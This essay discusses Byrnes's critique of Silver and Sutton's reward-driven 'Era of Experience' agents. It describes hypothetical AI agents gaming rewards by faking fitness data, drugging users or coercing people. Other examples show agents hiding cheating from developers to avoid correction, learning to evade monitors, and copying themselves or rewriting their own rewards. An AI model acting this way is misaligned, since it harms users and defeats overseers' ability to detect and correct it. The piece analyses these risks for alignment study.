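The proposal builds on a bolder hypothesis from *Reward is enough* (2021), which Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Silver and Sutton summarise it as the claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal may require many skills in a complex environment. For example, a tutor rewarded only for exam marks might have to learn to explain clearly, notice confusion and keep a bored student interested.

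Abel and colleagues proved that ordinary rewards can't express every task, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, which requires only that some simple reward leads to broad ability. A more practical difficulty is that the reward must be "optimised with great effectiveness". In the twenty-turn maze, nearly all the difficulty is in optimising the reward that well.

If the hypothesis is right, many different rewards could produce a capable agent, so the choice of reward would affect how the agent uses its abilities more than how capable it becomes. Steven Byrnes accepts much of this and is alarmed by it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes agrees that such agents may become extremely powerful but argues that no one knows how to make them care about people.

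### Raising the numbers without improving anyone's fitness

Byrnes gives examples of how an agent could exploit measured rewards. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could also force the user to exercise forever under threat of death. An agent rewarded for its user's Spanish exam result in five years could bribe or threaten the examiner, or gather money and computing power in case they proved useful.

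Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent one more signal to manipulate. Silver suggested in a podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress and stop making too many paperclips, though he said the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that such an agent could gain reward by forcing people to give positive feedback or by altering them to show less distress.

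Byrnes pictures the two-level scheme as a pair of buttons, "good" and "bad", that train a small system to choose weights for perhaps 100 signals. He calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". A clever method of choosing weights doesn't help if every choice leads to dangerous behaviour.

In the invented fitness example, with weights of 1, 4 and 0.5, putting the tracker on a paint shaker to record 30,000 extra steps earns 15 points, while moderate training earns 5.5. After the user complains, the upper level sets the weight for steps to 0. Moderate training then earns 4 points, but sleeping pills that add four hours of sleep a night earn 16. If the agent can inflate every signal without limit, cheating earns the most reward under any positive weights. Setting every weight to 0 removes the incentive to cheat, but it also leaves the agent with no reward to learn from.

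How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. An app that only sends messages can't move the tracker, though it could recommend the pills. Byrnes is writing about far more capable agents. The argument also depends on every available reward function being bad, which nobody has proved. Silver and Sutton's network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it might learn to give a low score when the tracker leaves the user's wrist.

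Byrnes expects agents to keep cheating under a learned reward of this sort, but in different ways, and offers to find the flaw in any fully specified version. That expectation is reasonable, because repairing the reward model in the counselling experiment led to new exploits. In the Atari games, however, fresh human feedback did prevent lasting exploitation.

### When an agent can foresee the correction

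Developers usually deal with such failures by trial and error, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes considers this a good method for today's systems and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and work around it.

Suppose the fitness agent can plan ahead and evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, which has weights of 1, 4 and 0.5. If it openly puts the tracker on the paint shaker, it earns 15 points in the first week. The developers then correct the reward function, and the agent goes back to moderate training, which is worth 5.5 points a week under the original one. If it hides the trick, which lowers its reward by 3 points a week, it earns 12 points every week.

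| Strategy | One week | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training throughout | 5.5 | 55 |
| Cheating openly until corrected | 15 | 64.5 |
| Cheating and hiding it | 12 | 120 |

Hiding gains nothing for an agent that cares only about the coming week, but it nearly doubles the return of one that plans ten weeks ahead. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might therefore reduce the danger. They would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of their agents. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a technique called MONA, want to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand.

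This argument holds only if the agent knows how its developers will react, cares about results far enough ahead, and hides its behaviour well. An early agent might have the first two traits but be bad at hiding, which would warn its developers. Byrnes fears that they would train away the visible signs and conclude that they had solved the problem. One reader replied that the outcome depends on how capable AI is when these fixes stop working, and that companies will have to invest in a real solution if the fixes fail early. Another reader doubted that companies learn from such failures.

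### A penalty for getting caught

Byrnes's point that a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught also applies to much weaker agents. Suppose a tutor gains 1 point in satisfaction by falsely telling a student that they are ready for the exam, and loses 10 points if someone discovers the lie. Lying then increases the tutor's expected reward whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 50 points lowers that threshold to 2%.

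The larger penalty reduces lying, but the lies that remain are the ones people are least likely to discover, and the agent also has an incentive to get better at hiding them. In OpenAI's experiment with programming tests, a model that lost reward for revealing plans to cheat kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. Ordinary training produced this, with no sign that the model had expected to be corrected.

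Byrnes goes further and expects an agent trained this way to be indifferent to people and to cooperate only while that serves its goals. He makes an exception for today's language models, which learn most of their behaviour by imitating human writing, so he takes their apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness. The exception matters for health and tutoring agents because a developer would probably start from a language model. Anthropic's experiment with cheating in programming tasks also showed that the reward alone doesn't determine how a model behaves in other situations.

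### A wrong reward and a wrong value function

In all these examples, the reward itself favours bad behaviour. Byrnes distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent's value function generalises wrongly. The difference matters because an agent that plans ahead uses its value function to judge plans, and receives the reward only after it has acted.

A fitness agent might learn over the summer that running outdoors leads to high rewards. In January it recommends a run on an icy road, and the user falls and has to rest for a month. The reward drops, as it should, and the agent lowers its estimate for winter runs. Byrnes thinks an agent that keeps learning will usually correct itself this way. The exceptions are irreversible actions, such as the agent copying itself to another computer or rewriting its own reward function, and situations the agent avoids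 and so never learns about.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. Some people with alcoholism change their own future rewards by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. These choices are sensible for a person, but an agent that does the equivalent has escaped the control of a programmer who relies on reward to shape it.

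One reader argued that goal misgeneralisation is the more likely failure. A young agent is too weak to force anyone to give it good ratings, so its value function would more probably settle on a complicated stand-in for reward that goes badly wrong in new situations. Byrnes replied that a capable learner keeps finding new ways to earn reward, including ways that were impossible when it was young. For example, nobody 100,000 years ago could have predicted ice cream or video games, but people invented them, and they trigger our innate rewards very effectively.

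The two errors could in theory cancel out, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect that. They also need different fixes, as in Ng's helicopter test. A better reward would stop the agent from faking steps but not from recommending the icy run.

### Would cheating agents be useful enough to build?

Another reader in the discussion argued that reward hacking limits capability too. An agent that writes convincing papers with false results isn't much use, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build anything extremely powerful.

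Byrnes replied with a simple alternative, a reward button that people press only when they are sure they won't regret it. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the owner can wait until the money is in the bank and check that it came from honest work. This could make the agent very profitable. Byrnes compares this method to controlling someone by being their only supplier of an addictive drug, which works until that person can take the supply.

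He doesn't think the button would work for research on AI safety, because people are often persuaded by wrong arguments and would press it for those too. The reader was more hopeful and thought that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. How easy checking is seems to vary by task. Lean can check a long proof, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

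### Sutton's and Silver's answers

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. His public talks mostly question whether people should try to control AI so tightly. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In September 2025 he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and that certain organisations and people who benefit from it stir it up, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

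Sutton has also asked why people already worry about AIs that don't yet exist. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton, in their proposal, reason about future agents' algorithms to predict what those agents will be able to do, and that people can apply the same reasoning to what the agents will want. Sutton doesn't explain in either of his arguments how to stop a fitness agent from faking its measurements.

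David Silver and Rich Sutton are now both trying to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, January 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

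In the WIRED interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver says that developing agents in simulations will help with safety because researchers will be able to watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. They could then find bad behaviour before it hurts anyone. This is still trial and error, though, so it depends on the agent behaving the same way outside the simulation.

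### Rewarding what an agent thinks

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because people learn from rewards and many are kind. He suspects that human social instincts work differently from the rewards in most AI research, which respond only to what an agent does and what happens as a result. A person can feel bad just from realising that a distant friend is in pain. Byrnes calls such rewards "non-behaviorist" and believes the brain produces them by detecting certain thoughts.

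For a tutor, this would mean a reward that responded to the intention to deceive a student, whether or not anyone discovered the lie. Byrnes doesn't know how to write one and says scientists don't yet understand how the brain does it. OpenAI's experiment is a warning too. A detector that monitored the network's internal activity might be harder to evade than one that monitored its written plans, but an agent could still learn to think in ways the detector missed.

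Readers of Byrnes's later posts on reward design have suggested other approaches. One recommended mathematical methods for changing an agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist being shut down or to fool its monitors, but noted that the evidence comes from toy models. Byrnes replied that these methods describe what goal an agent should have, and that someone still has to turn the description into working reward code. Another reader proposed searching for good reward functions in simulated worlds with many agents. Byrnes agreed that trial and error could help set the strengths of different drives, but only after theorists had found a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. He also warned that an agent might learn compassion for the other AIs in its simulation but remain indifferent to humans.
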